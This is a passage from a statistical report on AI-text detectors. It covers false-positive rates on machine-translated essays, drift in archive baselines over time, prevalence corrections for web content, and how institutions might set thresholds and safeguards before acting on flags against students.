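| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh | 27 | 7.9% |
| Binoculars, with a Gemma model | 28 | 8.2% |
| XLM-R, trained on Kazakh | 58 | 17.0% |

Three of the four detectors wrongly flagged translations at many times the 1% target rate. The fourth, Fast-DetectGPT, had a low rate, but this doesn't show that it handles translations well, because it caught only about a tenth of fully machine-written text. mDeBERTa caught 98.8% of that text and flagged only 0.8% of ordinary human passages, but it flagged translations about ten times as often as those passages.

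These figures combine three translators, and more than half of the passages came from NLLB-200, which few students use. They also concern Kazakh, which the main commercial detectors do not list as supported. Ozaman says that whether a detector should flag machine-translated text is a policy decision.

### Giving translation its own label

A detector could give translations their own label instead of classifying them as "human" or "AI". *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) adds this category because people often translate for harmless reasons and a detector may mistake the result for generated text. The paper also found translations hard to separate from similar kinds of text, especially when the test included generators that the detector had not been trained on.

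*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in 78 languages that labels texts as human-written, machine-generated, machine-translated, or a mixture of human and AI work. It scores detectors by macro-F1, which combines how many texts of each kind a detector finds with how often its labels are right, and averages over the four kinds. Detectors tested on languages outside their training scored at best 80.6% on widely used languages and 62.1% on languages with little text online. Training on all the languages together raised the best score for the second group to 82.0%.

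Macro-F1 is not a false-positive rate, and one would be hard to calculate for translated human writing from *BLUFF*. The benchmark has 156,886 machine-translated texts, exactly two for each of its 78,443 AI-generated or AI-edited items, so they appear to be translations of those items. A detector that flagged them as AI would often be right. For a university, the benchmark mainly shows that software can't yet be trusted to tell translated essays from generated ones.

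Detectors may also disagree about the same translations. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* describes 57 articles by one Italian Wikipedia editor that Binoculars flagged and GPTZero did not. The editor noted that the articles were translations from the French Wikipedia. Translation is a plausible explanation for the flags, but Binoculars might instead flag ordinary Italian prose too often.

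### A test with dated originals

None of these studies took a large set of dated essays in other languages, translated them into English with current tools, and ran them through the leading commercial detectors. The evidence is therefore thinnest on the case that matters most to English-language universities. A university, or several together, could fill the gap as follows:

1. Collect 500 originals in each of four languages that its students speak, for example Spanish, German, Chinese and Arabic. Coursework from partner universities with upload records from before the cut-off would be ideal. Take one text of 300 to 600 words per author, and have a native speaker read 50 in each language for signs of machine translation.
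2. Translate every original into English with the current versions of Google Translate, DeepL and a chatbot. Tell the chatbot to add and omit nothing. Then run the chatbot again with a request to improve the style as well, because many writers will ask for that. Record the versions, dates and prompts.
3. Pay professional translators to translate 100 of the originals in each language without software. Many translators now start from a machine draft, so the contract must forbid it.
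4. Add 500 English essays by native speakers from before the cut-off, on similar subjects and of similar length.
5. Have a chatbot write 100 essays in each language on the same questions, and translate them in the same ways. These show whether the detector can still recognise AI-written text after translation.
6. Run everything through one version of the detector, using the label that would lead to an accusation.

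If the detector flags none of the 500 translations from one language by one tool, the rate for that combination is probably below 0.6%. A sample of 500 originals also allows useful comparisons between tools. If the detector flags 3% of the chatbot's translations and 0.5% of Google Translate's, McNemar's test has a more than 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 originals, the chance is only slightly above 50%. When combining results across tools, the tester should treat all the translations of one essay as one group.

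The human translations help identify the cause of any errors. If the detector flags software translations much more often than human translations of the same essays, the software's wording is the likely cause. If it flags both more often than the native speakers' essays, it may be reacting to the subject matter or to a style of argument that survives translation. A department that can run only part of the test should choose the language and translation tool its students use most, and keep all 500 originals.

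## Applying an archive's rate to writing of today

A university can use an archive to measure how often a detector flags essays that people wrote before chatbots, but it needs the rate for essays that people are writing now. To apply the archive's rate to new essays, it has to assume that the detector flags new human writing as often as old human writing of the same kind. This stability assumption is hard to test because a test needs new essays that are certainly human, and the university used an archive because it lacked such essays.

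The rate could go up or down because people now write differently, because the questions or the writers are different, or because the maker has updated the detector.

### Ten years of human abstracts

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, avoided the problem by moving the cut-off back to 2010, as if chatbots had spread soon after that year and a detector maker had only older human text to train on. They trained a small classifier on scientific abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them, then ran it on abstracts from later years up to 2020, when nearly all abstracts were still certain to be human-written.

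The classifier, which judged single sentences, wrongly flagged 14.1% of the human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. Someone who applied the rate from the 2010 abstracts in 2020 would have expected about half as many false positives as there were.

A method that estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection from how often certain words occur, without judging individual texts, drifted even further. Weixin Liang, who led the 2023 TOEFL test, published it with others in 2024. With 2010 abstracts as its model of human writing, the method estimated that 2.3% of sentences were AI-written in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020, though the true share was close to zero in both years.

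The drift is probably much smaller for a commercial detector that scores whole essays. The classifier in the earlier test judged single sentences, which is far harder, and had trained on one narrow kind of text. The gap was also ten years, while an archive that ends in 2022 is only four years old. Ren and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained detectors on 2020 abstracts and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary classifiers estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the rise estimated by a version that also learned from unlabelled recent abstracts. In the earlier test, this adapted version had recognised human sentences almost equally well in 2010 (90.2%) and 2020 (89.8%). Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the adapted version's. Nobody knows the true share for 2025, so the agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that either estimate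 is right.

### Human prose that resembles a chatbot's

Since 2022, people have been reading chatbot prose every day. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) suggests that researchers who see a lot of it may adopt its style without noticing. That would raise the false-positive rate, because detectors react to that style.

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found signs that some researchers are instead avoiding words that readers associate with chatbots. They seem to pay less attention to more common words. "Is" and "are" have gradually become rarer in arXiv abstracts, which the paper attributes to the growing influence of language models. But word counts can't distinguish researchers who let a chatbot edit their abstracts from those who have started to write like one. Only the second group matters for the false-positive rate, and any collection of recent writing is likely to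 contain both.

The manuscripts from the editing company Wordvice have the same limitation. Park and colleagues compared unedited documents from 2018–2022 with those from 2023–2025, treating the later ones as human too, although some clients may have used a chatbot before submitting them. Most flag rates changed little. Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 24.7% to 25.8% and LastDE+'s from 19.5% to 22.1%, while Binoculars stayed at 0.1% or less. If the clients' English had become much more like a chatbot's, for whatever reason, the rates would probably have risen more.

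MAGE's rate fell from 21.9% to 10.1%. This detector tends to flag awkward English but not the edited version, so the later manuscripts may have been more fluent when they arrived. Editing also changed MAGE's scores less in the later period, by an average of 0.03 compared with 0.13 before, which fits that explanation. But the company's clients may also have changed, since the number of documents fell from about 21,000 a year to about 10,000. People who once paid for editing may now use a chatbot instead.

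A direct test would need new writing from people who certainly had no help. Ren and colleagues know of no way to get it except to pay writers, and they point out that paid writing differs from ordinary writing. One benchmark, AITDNA, includes 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Universities could get such writing more cheaply from supervised exams. If students answered similar questions by hand in 2019 and 2026, staff could type up both sets and compare the flag rates. Exam answers aren't coursework, but a clear rise would suggest that the archive's rate is out of date.

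### New questions and different writers

The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied changed one of its essay questions in 2023. Leaving out the essay on the old question lowers GPTZero's false-positive rate for 2022, under the strictest setting, from 1.4% of applicants to 0.8%. About five of the dozen or so applicants whom GPTZero wrongly flagged that year were flagged only because of that essay. These are small numbers, but they show how much one question can affect the rate. The archive contains no answers to the new question, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate for them. The same is true of essays on any subject that did not exist before the cut-off, such as ChatGPT.

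The researchers also checked whether the writing had changed for reasons other than AI. After they adjusted for the applicants' backgrounds, the grammar, style and clarity of the essays showed no measurable change from 2020 to 2022, and then improved sharply. But over those three control years, the share of applicants with an essay that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed" nearly doubled. So the rate of flagged writing can change even when the usual measures of writing quality do not, at least under a loose label such as "AI or mixed".

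A change in the mix of texts is easier to correct for, by measuring the error rate for each kind of text separately and weighting the rates by the present mix. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran Liang's word-counting method on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. It wrongly estimated that 13.1% of review papers, which survey other people's research, and 1.9% of other papers were AI-written. If reviews grew from 15% to 30% of all papers (invented figures), the average error would rise from 3.6% to 5.3%, even though the rate for each kind of paper stayed the same.

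### Updates to the detector

An update can change the false-positive rate, but a tester who still has the archive can measure it again. Updates are a bigger problem for sensitivity, which an archive cannot measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34.0% of its abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on text from older models. Detection improved greatly with version 3.3.2 in May. Pangram had reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text, and the researchers suggest that differences in text length and prompts might explain the gap. A university's Pangram flag rates for February, April and June would therefore reflect three different sensitivities.

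### Five million web pages

The largest attempt to apply an archive's rate to later writing is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. It covers 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 web domains, taken from 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers sorted each scan's domains into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked sites link to a site, so that the sample would include enough pages from the few most central domains. They then sampled up to 20,000 domains per scan, drew pages at random within each domain, and kept those with at least 500 characters of text.

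The 30 scans from before 2022 serve as the control. Because the same procedure produced the old and new pages, the control is closer to the text under study than a separate benchmark could be. The researchers also used two open detectors that do not change, so no update could affect the trend. The open Pangram model scored every page, and Binoculars scored only pages containing English.

They set each threshold to flag 1% of human text from benchmarks. On the control pages, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Binoculars flagged 3.0% and 2.8%. The bilingual pages went through the model's English settings, and a page can count as bilingual because of a menu or footer in another language, so many of them probably looked unlike anything in the benchmark. Even among English-only pages, the rates depended on the kind of page:

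| English-only control pages | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Pages also became longer over the study. The share with 300 words or more rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. If the false-positive rate at each length stayed at its control value, this shift would raise the open model's average rate by about 0.1 percentage points and lower Binoculars' by about 0.2. A change in the mix of page lengths can therefore move two detectors' rates in opposite directions, though the effect here is small.

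The flags on control pages are very probably errors. The commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 pages that the open model flagged in the sample both scored, and the open model and Binoculars flagged the same pages no more often than expected by chance.

### Correcting the flagged share

With a false-positive rate and a sensitivity, a researcher can estimate how much of a collection is AI-written. Flags come from two sources, AI-written texts that the detector catches and human texts that it wrongly flags:

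flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

Multiplying out the last term gives

flagged share = false-positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

and therefore

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, published in 1978. Suppose the open model flags 2,700 of 10,000 recent English-only pages, or 27% (an invented figure). Its control false-positive rate is 4.5%, and its sensitivity is 72.5% on benchmarks it was not trained on. The estimated prevalence is (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 33.1%, which is 3,309 pages. At those rates, the model would correctly flag 2,399 of the 3,309 pages and wrongly flag 301 of the other 6,691, which adds up to the 2,700 flagged.

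The estimate is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more AI-written pages than it wrongly flags human ones. It also depends heavily on the two rates:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5%, from the control pages | 72.5% | 33.1% |
| 1%, the target on benchmark text | 72.5% | 36.4% |
| 9%, if the control rate had doubled | 72.5% | 28.3% |
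| 4.5% | 60%, if newer models were harder to catch | 40.5% |

A change in the false-positive rate affects the correction more for bilingual pages. If the model flagged 40% of them, the estimated AI-written share would be 26.1% at the control rate of 28.5%, but 16.7% if the true false-positive rate had risen by five points. Dividing by a small difference also magnifies chance errors in the flagged share, by a factor of about 1.5 for the English-only pages and 2.3 for the bilingual ones. If sensitivity were no higher than the false-positive rate, the formula would be useless. If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the result is negative, which usually means there is too little AI-written text to measure.

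The stability assumption therefore matters less the further the flagged share is above the false-positive rate. GPTZero flagged 56.1% of applicants to the master's program in 2025, against an average of 0.8% in the control years. Even if its false-positive rate had risen tenfold, to 8%, and it had missed no AI users, the corrected share would still be 52.3%, and any misses would make it higher. But if a detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 2% of a department's essays, a rise in its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1.5% would cut the corrected share from 1.7% to 0.6%.

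### Separate rates for each kind of page

The web study's statistical model makes this correction for many kinds of page at once. It sorts pages into cells by language group, length, PageRank tier and type of domain, and 394 of the 432 possible cells occur in the data. Each cell has its own prevalence in each scan and its own false-positive rate for each detector. Cells that share a feature, such as length, share part of their estimates, so data from similar cells helps estimate the rates for cells with few pages. To get a figure for the whole web, the researchers weight each cell by the number of pages it represents.

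The model is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The control pages determine the false-positive rates. For the most typical kind of page, the model starts from a pre-2022 prevalence of about 1% rather than exactly zero, which leaves room for a little text from early generators. Sensitivity comes from labelled benchmarks, and the model accounts for how much their results differ.

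It also relaxes the stability assumption by letting each detector's error rates shift once after the control period. The researchers chose in advance how large a shift to expect. For a cell with a false-positive rate of 4.5%, a typical shift would bring the rate to 2.8% or 7.2%. The model then estimates that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimated share was 32.8% for English-only pages, 17.0% for pages without English, and about 6% for .edu and .gov sites.

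The interval is narrow because it takes the single shift for granted. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Change in error rates after the control period | Estimated share, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| One shift, as in the published estimate | 23.6% |
| Gradual change from scan to scan | 9% to 22% |

The first version fits the data much worse than the second. The third, which the researchers tried only on a small part of the sample, fits about as well as the second. Flags can increase after 2022 because of more AI-written text or more false positives, and flag counts alone can't separate the two. If the false-positive rate can change freely, the model attributes part of the recent rise to it. The researchers therefore describe their figure as conditional on a single change. The qualitative findings are safer because they held in every version that allowed one shift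 and let prevalence change over time. AI text was more common on English-only pages than on pages without English, and least common on .edu and .gov sites.

Binoculars, the second detector, adds little in practice, though it could in principle help to separate the two causes because its errors on human text are unrelated to the first one's. It caught between a third and three quarters of the AI-written text in the benchmarks, but in the latest scans it flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open model flags. In the statistical model, the reason is poor sensitivity on real web pages, which is plausible for a method from 2024. It is also possible that the open model now flags many more human pages than it did before 2022. The researchers ran Pangram 4 only on control pages and benchmarks. Running it on a few thousand pages from 2026 would be a useful check, because it made almost no errors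 on the control pages.

### Other studies with an old baseline

Elazar and Antoniak apply the same formula to arXiv papers, with separate baselines for reviews and for other papers. After the correction, the word-counting method puts the AI-written share of computer science reviews at 12.9% in 2023 and 28.2% in 2025, and that of other papers at 6.2% and 18.9%. Pangram flagged none of the papers from 2020 to 2022, so its figures needed no correction. They are 7.4% in 2023 and 43.3% in 2025 for reviews, and 2.7% and 23.3% for other papers. Both methods show that the shares rose and that reviews have more AI text, but they differ by 15 points on reviews in 2025. A good baseline removes one source of error, but the methods still measure different things. The word-counting method estimates a share from word counts, while Pangram's figures count papers, including those it labeled only "possibly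 AI".

Some studies only subtract the false-positive rate. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Russo and colleagues did this with GPTZero's results on ICLR peer reviews. The result is a lower bound on AI use, because it ignores the texts that the detector missed. In the example above, subtraction alone would give 22.5% instead of 33.1%. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* instead uses old articles to set its thresholds at a false-positive rate of 1%, and also reports a lower bound. All of these studies rely on the stability assumption, since they apply a rate from old text to new text.

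### Why the correction cannot settle a single case

In the example of 10,000 pages, about 300 of the 2,700 flags are wrong, and about 900 of the unflagged pages are AI-written. The formula corrects for both kinds of error, so the estimate for the whole collection can be accurate even though more than a thousand verdicts are wrong. But the correction doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it can't clear the author of a wrongly flagged page.

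An average also hides errors that repeatedly affect the same people. The open model's false positives clustered on certain websites. If it flags every page of a human-written site, that site's false-positive rate is 100%, whatever the rate for its cell. Similarly, a student whose style triggers the detector will be wrongly flagged more often than the average suggests.

The web study describes how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after awarding the prize, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story. The author denies using AI. Even a perfect estimate of how much new short fiction is AI-written would not show who wrote this story. The study's researchers say that none of their detector results should be treated as conclusive evidence of authorship, and Ren and colleagues likewise published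 only estimates for whole collections when they did not know who had written the texts.

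## From an error rate to a rule for acting on flags

A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote it. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. It depends on prevalence and sensitivity as well as the false-positive rate.

In any pile of essays, the share that is AI-written and flagged is prevalence × sensitivity, and the share that is human-written and flagged is (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Therefore

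positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

The table applies this to 1,000 essays, assuming the detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones. Each cell gives the number of innocent writers flagged and the share of flags that are correct.

| AI-written essays | False-positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 1 innocent, 95% right | 10 innocent, 65% right | 39 innocent, 31% right |
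| 100 (10%) | 1 innocent, 99% right | 9 innocent, 91% right | 36 innocent, 71% right |
| 500 (50%) | 0 or 1 innocent, 99.9% right | 5 innocent, 99% right | 20 innocent, 96% right |

At a 4% false positive rate, a flag is right one time in three in a class where hardly anyone uses AI, and 96% of the time in a class where half the students do. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are right about 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time when half are.

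An honest student's risk of a false flag, though, is 4% in every row of the last column, whatever their classmates do.

The same formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that AI wrote a flagged essay are the odds before the scan multiplied by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. For a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the multiplier is 90. If AI wrote 2% of the essays, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 90:49, a probability of about 65%.

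Nobody knows the prevalence in advance, but a university can get round this. Wrong flags can't exceed the false-positive rate times the total number of essays, so the share of flags that are wrong is at most

false-positive rate / share of essays flagged.

GPTZero's strictest setting flagged 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, and 0.3% of those from 2022, the control year with the highest rate. If that error rate has held, at most about 1% of the 2025 flags are wrong, as are at most about 3% of the flags from 2023, when the tool flagged 9.0% of essays. In a department where the same tool flags only 1.5% of essays, up to one flag in five could be wrong.

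### Using the upper end of the interval

An institution that may punish people should also run the calculation with the upper end of the false-positive rate's interval. If a detector flagged none of 495 archive texts, its measured false-positive rate is zero, but the upper end of the interval is 0.74%. At that rate and a prevalence of 2%, the detector would wrongly flag about seven of 1,000 essays, and its positive predictive value would be 71%.

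For a detector that wrongly flagged 2 of 20,100 human-written texts, the upper end of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 0.036%. At that rate, the expected number of innocent students flagged is below one, and 98% of flags are correct.

### Two groups under one threshold

The invented university from the discussion of intervals found that its detector flagged 1% of 2,000 old essays by native speakers and 3% of 100 by second-language writers. The overall rate of 1.1% looked acceptable. The university now scans 10,000 new essays, 8,000 from native speakers and 2,000 from second-language writers. AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group, and the detector catches 90% of those.

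| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written essays | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 720 | 180 |
| Innocent writers flagged, at the measured rate | 72 | 54 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 77% |
| Innocent writers flagged, at the upper end (1.5% and 8.5%) | 108 | 153 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 54% |

The average false-positive rate is 1.4%, but second-language writers, who submit a fifth of the essays, receive 43% of the false accusations. At the upper end of the range, they receive 59%, and a flag on one of their essays is correct only slightly more than half the time.

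Checking only how often flags are right can hide this difference. If half the second-language writers' essays were AI-written, the detector would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 30, so 97% of its flags on that group would be right, a higher share than for native speakers. An honest second-language writer would still be three times as likely as an honest native speaker to be falsely accused. An institution therefore has to compare the groups' false-positive rates.

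Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some inequality of this kind is unavoidable. The argument uses total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources of text give to the same set of texts. If a student's writing is within distance d of a chatbot's, no detector can flag the chatbot's text more than d more often than it flags the student's. So if a share s of students are that close, the average false-positive rate is at least

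s × (sensitivity − d).

Suppose the writing of 10% of honest students is within 0.05 of a chatbot's in total variation distance. A detector that catches 80% of chatbot text must then flag at least 75% of those students' texts, which makes its false positive rate across all honest students at least 7.5%. If 10,000 honest students each submit one text and every flag leads to an accusation, at least 750 of them would be falsely accused on average.

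The inequality is sound, but Garland says that the inputs are illustrative, and the evidence for them includes the 61.3% false-positive rate that Liang and colleagues measured in 2023. Working backwards from a more recent detector's false-positive rate gives a more hopeful answer. Pangram's rate on the 2022 admissions essays was at most about 0.2%. If it catches 97% of fully AI-written admissions essays, as it did with other kinds of text, then at most about 0.2% of those applicants write within 0.05 of a chatbot. The share could be much larger among beginners in English.

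Garland recommends measuring the false-positive rate separately by first language, degree programme, year and type of task, using the detector only where that rate is low enough, and setting a separate threshold for each group. Setting thresholds by first language means judging identical essays differently depending on who handed them in. A single threshold strict enough for the worst-affected group avoids this, but it misses more AI writing in every group.

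### The policy cap

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap. It then sets each detector's threshold to meet that cap on the same human texts and compares how much AI text each detector misses. This avoids the problem that a score of 0.8 means different things in different products. Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, explains that the institution must still check whether the share of missed AI text is acceptable.

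The table shows the share of passages by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, that each detector missed under four caps.

| Detector | Cap 0.01% | Cap 0.5% | Cap 1% | Cap 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Originality.ai | 51% | 23% | 14% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's open detector, 2019 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97% |

At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of passages, depending on the chatbot, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. On these figures, Pangram is the better choice.

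GPTZero's row is misleading. The 14 or so human passages that it wrongly flagged apparently shared its highest score, so the only way to wrongly flag less than 0.5% of human passages was to flag nothing. The company disputes the score that the researchers used. The last row may also be misleading because of the suspected mix-up of labels for that detector.

The sample is also too small to test the strictest cap. A 0.01% cap allows only a fifth of a false flag in 1,992 human texts, and Pangram and Originality.ai each flagged one text, a rate of 0.05%, or five times the cap. Even with a 0.5% cap, a threshold that produces ten false flags in this sample could have a true rate of 0.9%. A detector could make at most three errors for the upper end of its confidence interval to stay below 0.5%.

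Where a detector gives only labels, applying a cap means choosing a label. In the 2022 admissions essays, three rules met a cap of 0.5%:

| Rule | Essays flagged, 2022 | Upper end | Essays flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram "AI" | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23.2% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.3% | 0.5% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.4% | 0.6% | 32.6% |

If the old rates still hold, wrong flags account for at most half a percentage point of each 2025 figure, so nearly all the difference between the rules comes from AI writing that the looser ones catch. The university should pick the third rule if it goes by the measured rate, but reject it if it goes by the upper end, in which case GPTZero's strictest setting is a close call.

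At a false-flag rate of 0.5% per essay, an honest student who submits 40 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent. Keeping that chance to 1% over a whole degree would require a rate of about 0.025% per essay. Confirming that rate would take at least 12,000 archive essays with no flags. A cap on the average rate can still leave some students with a higher one. But capping the rate at 1% for every student can severely limit detection. If one student's writing is within 0.05 of a chatbot's in total variation distance, Garland's inequality implies that no detector meeting that cap can catch more than 6% of the AI essays.

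### Who sets the cap

The cap depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If punishing an innocent student is 20 times as bad as letting an AI user go, a penalty is justified only when the odds that the flag is right are better than 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. In the first table, a detector with a 1% false positive rate fails this test when the prevalence of AI use is 10%, because the odds are only 10 to 1, but passes when it is 50%.

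On its own, this rule allows a higher false-positive rate when more people cheat, which is unfair to honest writers. At a prevalence of 50%, even a detector with a 4% false-positive rate passes, although it wrongly flags 20 innocent people in every 1,000 essays. An institution also needs a cap on the false-positive rate, which limits an honest person's risk however many other people cheat.

The body that makes the misconduct rules should choose the cap, with students represented, because students are harmed both by false accusations and by missed AI use, which lets AI users get better marks than honest students. The detector's maker should not choose it, since it profits from the sale and suffers nothing from a false accusation. Nor should individual teachers, who would each choose differently and might do so after seeing a score. Outside universities, the damage from a false accusation can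 be harder to undo. NPR describes writers who fear losing jobs or reputations before they can prove a detector wrong.

The price of the software matters little compared with the staff time spent on false flags. Jabarian and Imas put the cost of each correctly flagged AI passage at 2.3 US cents for Pangram and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. With the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, a university scanning 10,000 honest essays would get about 50 false flags. If each took three hours of staff time (an invented figure), they would take 150 hours in total.

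Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap in education, partly because it would leave light help, such as Grammarly corrections, mostly unflagged. A strict cap probably does reduce such flags, but one set using untouched human essays doesn't guarantee a low flag rate for corrected ones. The university would also have to test the detector on corrected essays.

### What the safeguards remove

Institutions often say they don't rely on a flag alone, and list the extra steps they take. The same arithmetic shows how much each step helps. The calculation starts from the middle cell of the first table, which has 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and a detector that correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9. All the inputs except the staff's record are invented.

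| Extra step | AI-written essays still flagged | Innocent writers still flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the same detector again | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Second detector, unrelated errors (catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%) | 72 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Second detector that repeats half the errors | 72 | 4.5 | 94% |
| Minimum length, where a tenth of essays are short and cause a third of the errors | 81 | 6 | 93% |
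| Higher threshold that halves the errors and catches 80% | 80 | 4.5 | 95% |
| Staff reread the essay without seeing the verdict | 64 | 3 | 96% |
| Request for drafts, which 80% of honest writers and 20% of AI users can supply | 72 | 1.8 | 98% |

A second detector helps only as much as its errors differ from the first one's. On old web pages, the errors of an open classifier and of Binoculars were unrelated, which is the ideal case. In the 2023 TOEFL test, the errors of the seven detectors overlapped. All seven wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 essays, compared with at most three if their errors had been unrelated, so running a second one of them often just repeated the first result.

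The second detector also has to be accurate. GLTR flagged nearly all the old manuscripts that Park and colleagues collected, so using it to confirm another detector's flags on them would clear almost nobody.

Requiring two flags lets more AI text through, though perhaps not as much as the table suggests, since detectors tend to miss the same texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts in *RAID* that Pangram's open model had missed, and 4% of those that the open model had caught. A second "human" result from the same company's detectors is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

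**A minimum length** prevents errors caused by too little text. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words, but almost none of the longer texts in the same study. A minimum length does not protect people whose style triggers the detector at any length. It would also have raised the rate of wrong flags for the open Pangram model on old web pages, because that model flagged longer pages more often than short ones.

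Raising the threshold reduces false positives when the wrongly flagged human texts have middling scores, as most of Fast-DetectGPT's did in the *RAID* figures that Li and Wan reproduce. But some detectors give very high scores to the human texts they wrongly flag. When Jabarian and Imas raised Originality.ai's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the false-positive rate stayed at 0.11%, while the share of Claude Opus 4 passages the detector missed rose from 37% to 42%.

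**Human review** is weaker than it sounds if the reviewer only rereads the essay. The table assumes reviewers perform like the admissions staff Isley and colleagues tested. The published figures imply that those staff leaned towards "AI" for about 71% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones, going by GPTZero's labels. A reviewer with that record would clear six of the nine innocent students, but also 26 AI users. This estimate is optimistic, because a reviewer who already knows the detector's verdict will probably tend to agree with it, and a human essay that the detector wrongly flagged may also look more like AI to a reader.

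**Asking for drafts** brings in a different kind of evidence, which the finished text does not contain. Schnell lists notes, version histories, supervised writing and oral questions, and points out that an examiner, unlike a detector, can choose the next question based on the last answer. Drafts can also settle the case of a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and translated it with DeepL, since the Spanish original shows who composed it.

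But an honest student who saved no drafts looks the same as one who had AI write the essay. A university that wants to count missing drafts as evidence should tell all students, before setting the essay, to keep them. Schnell notes that performance in oral questioning depends on time pressure and verbal fluency, so a viva could disadvantage the same second-language writers whom the detector wrongly flagged.

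### Scores and impressions

A flag from even an excellent detector does not establish misconduct. Schnell separates four steps: the text resembles AI writing, AI produced it, this student used AI, and this student broke the rules. A detector's error rate covers the first two at most. Karr and colleagues point out that English learners may legitimately use AI for translation or clarity, and that such edits can raise a detector's score. The score can't show whether the help was permitted.

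For a student whose ordinary style triggers the detector one time in five, a flag multiplies the odds by only 4.5 instead of 90, and the student cannot show this from the score. Garland concludes that scores should never be the sole evidence in a misconduct case. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a Higher Education Policy Institute post by the head of an education technology company, also warns against trusting the score. However, it starts from the 2023 TOEFL test, which is weak evidence about the detectors on sale now.

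Banning detectors would still leave teachers with their suspicions, which are weak evidence. In the admissions experiment, a reader's leaning towards "AI" multiplied the odds that an essay was AI-written by about two. A flag from a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.3% of human ones multiplies those odds by 300, or by 180 if the false-flag rate is at its upper end of 0.5%. If 10% of essays are AI-written, the reader's impression raises the probability to about 19%, and the flag raises it to 97%, or 95% at the upper end. The comparison slightly favours the detector because the readers were scored against GPTZero's labels, but the gap is large enough to remain after a substantial correction.

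Suspicion also harms applicants without any formal accusation. The master's program never screened its essays with a detector, but Isley and colleagues estimate that each essay GPTZero flagged lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. In the experiment, staff gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. After the researchers adjusted for suspicion and writing quality, whether GPTZero flagged an essay made no detectable difference to its marks, so a human writer who sounded like a chatbot would have been marked down as much as someone who used one. Nobody can appeal against a mark lowered by unstated suspicion, or measure how often this happens in ordinary admissions work.

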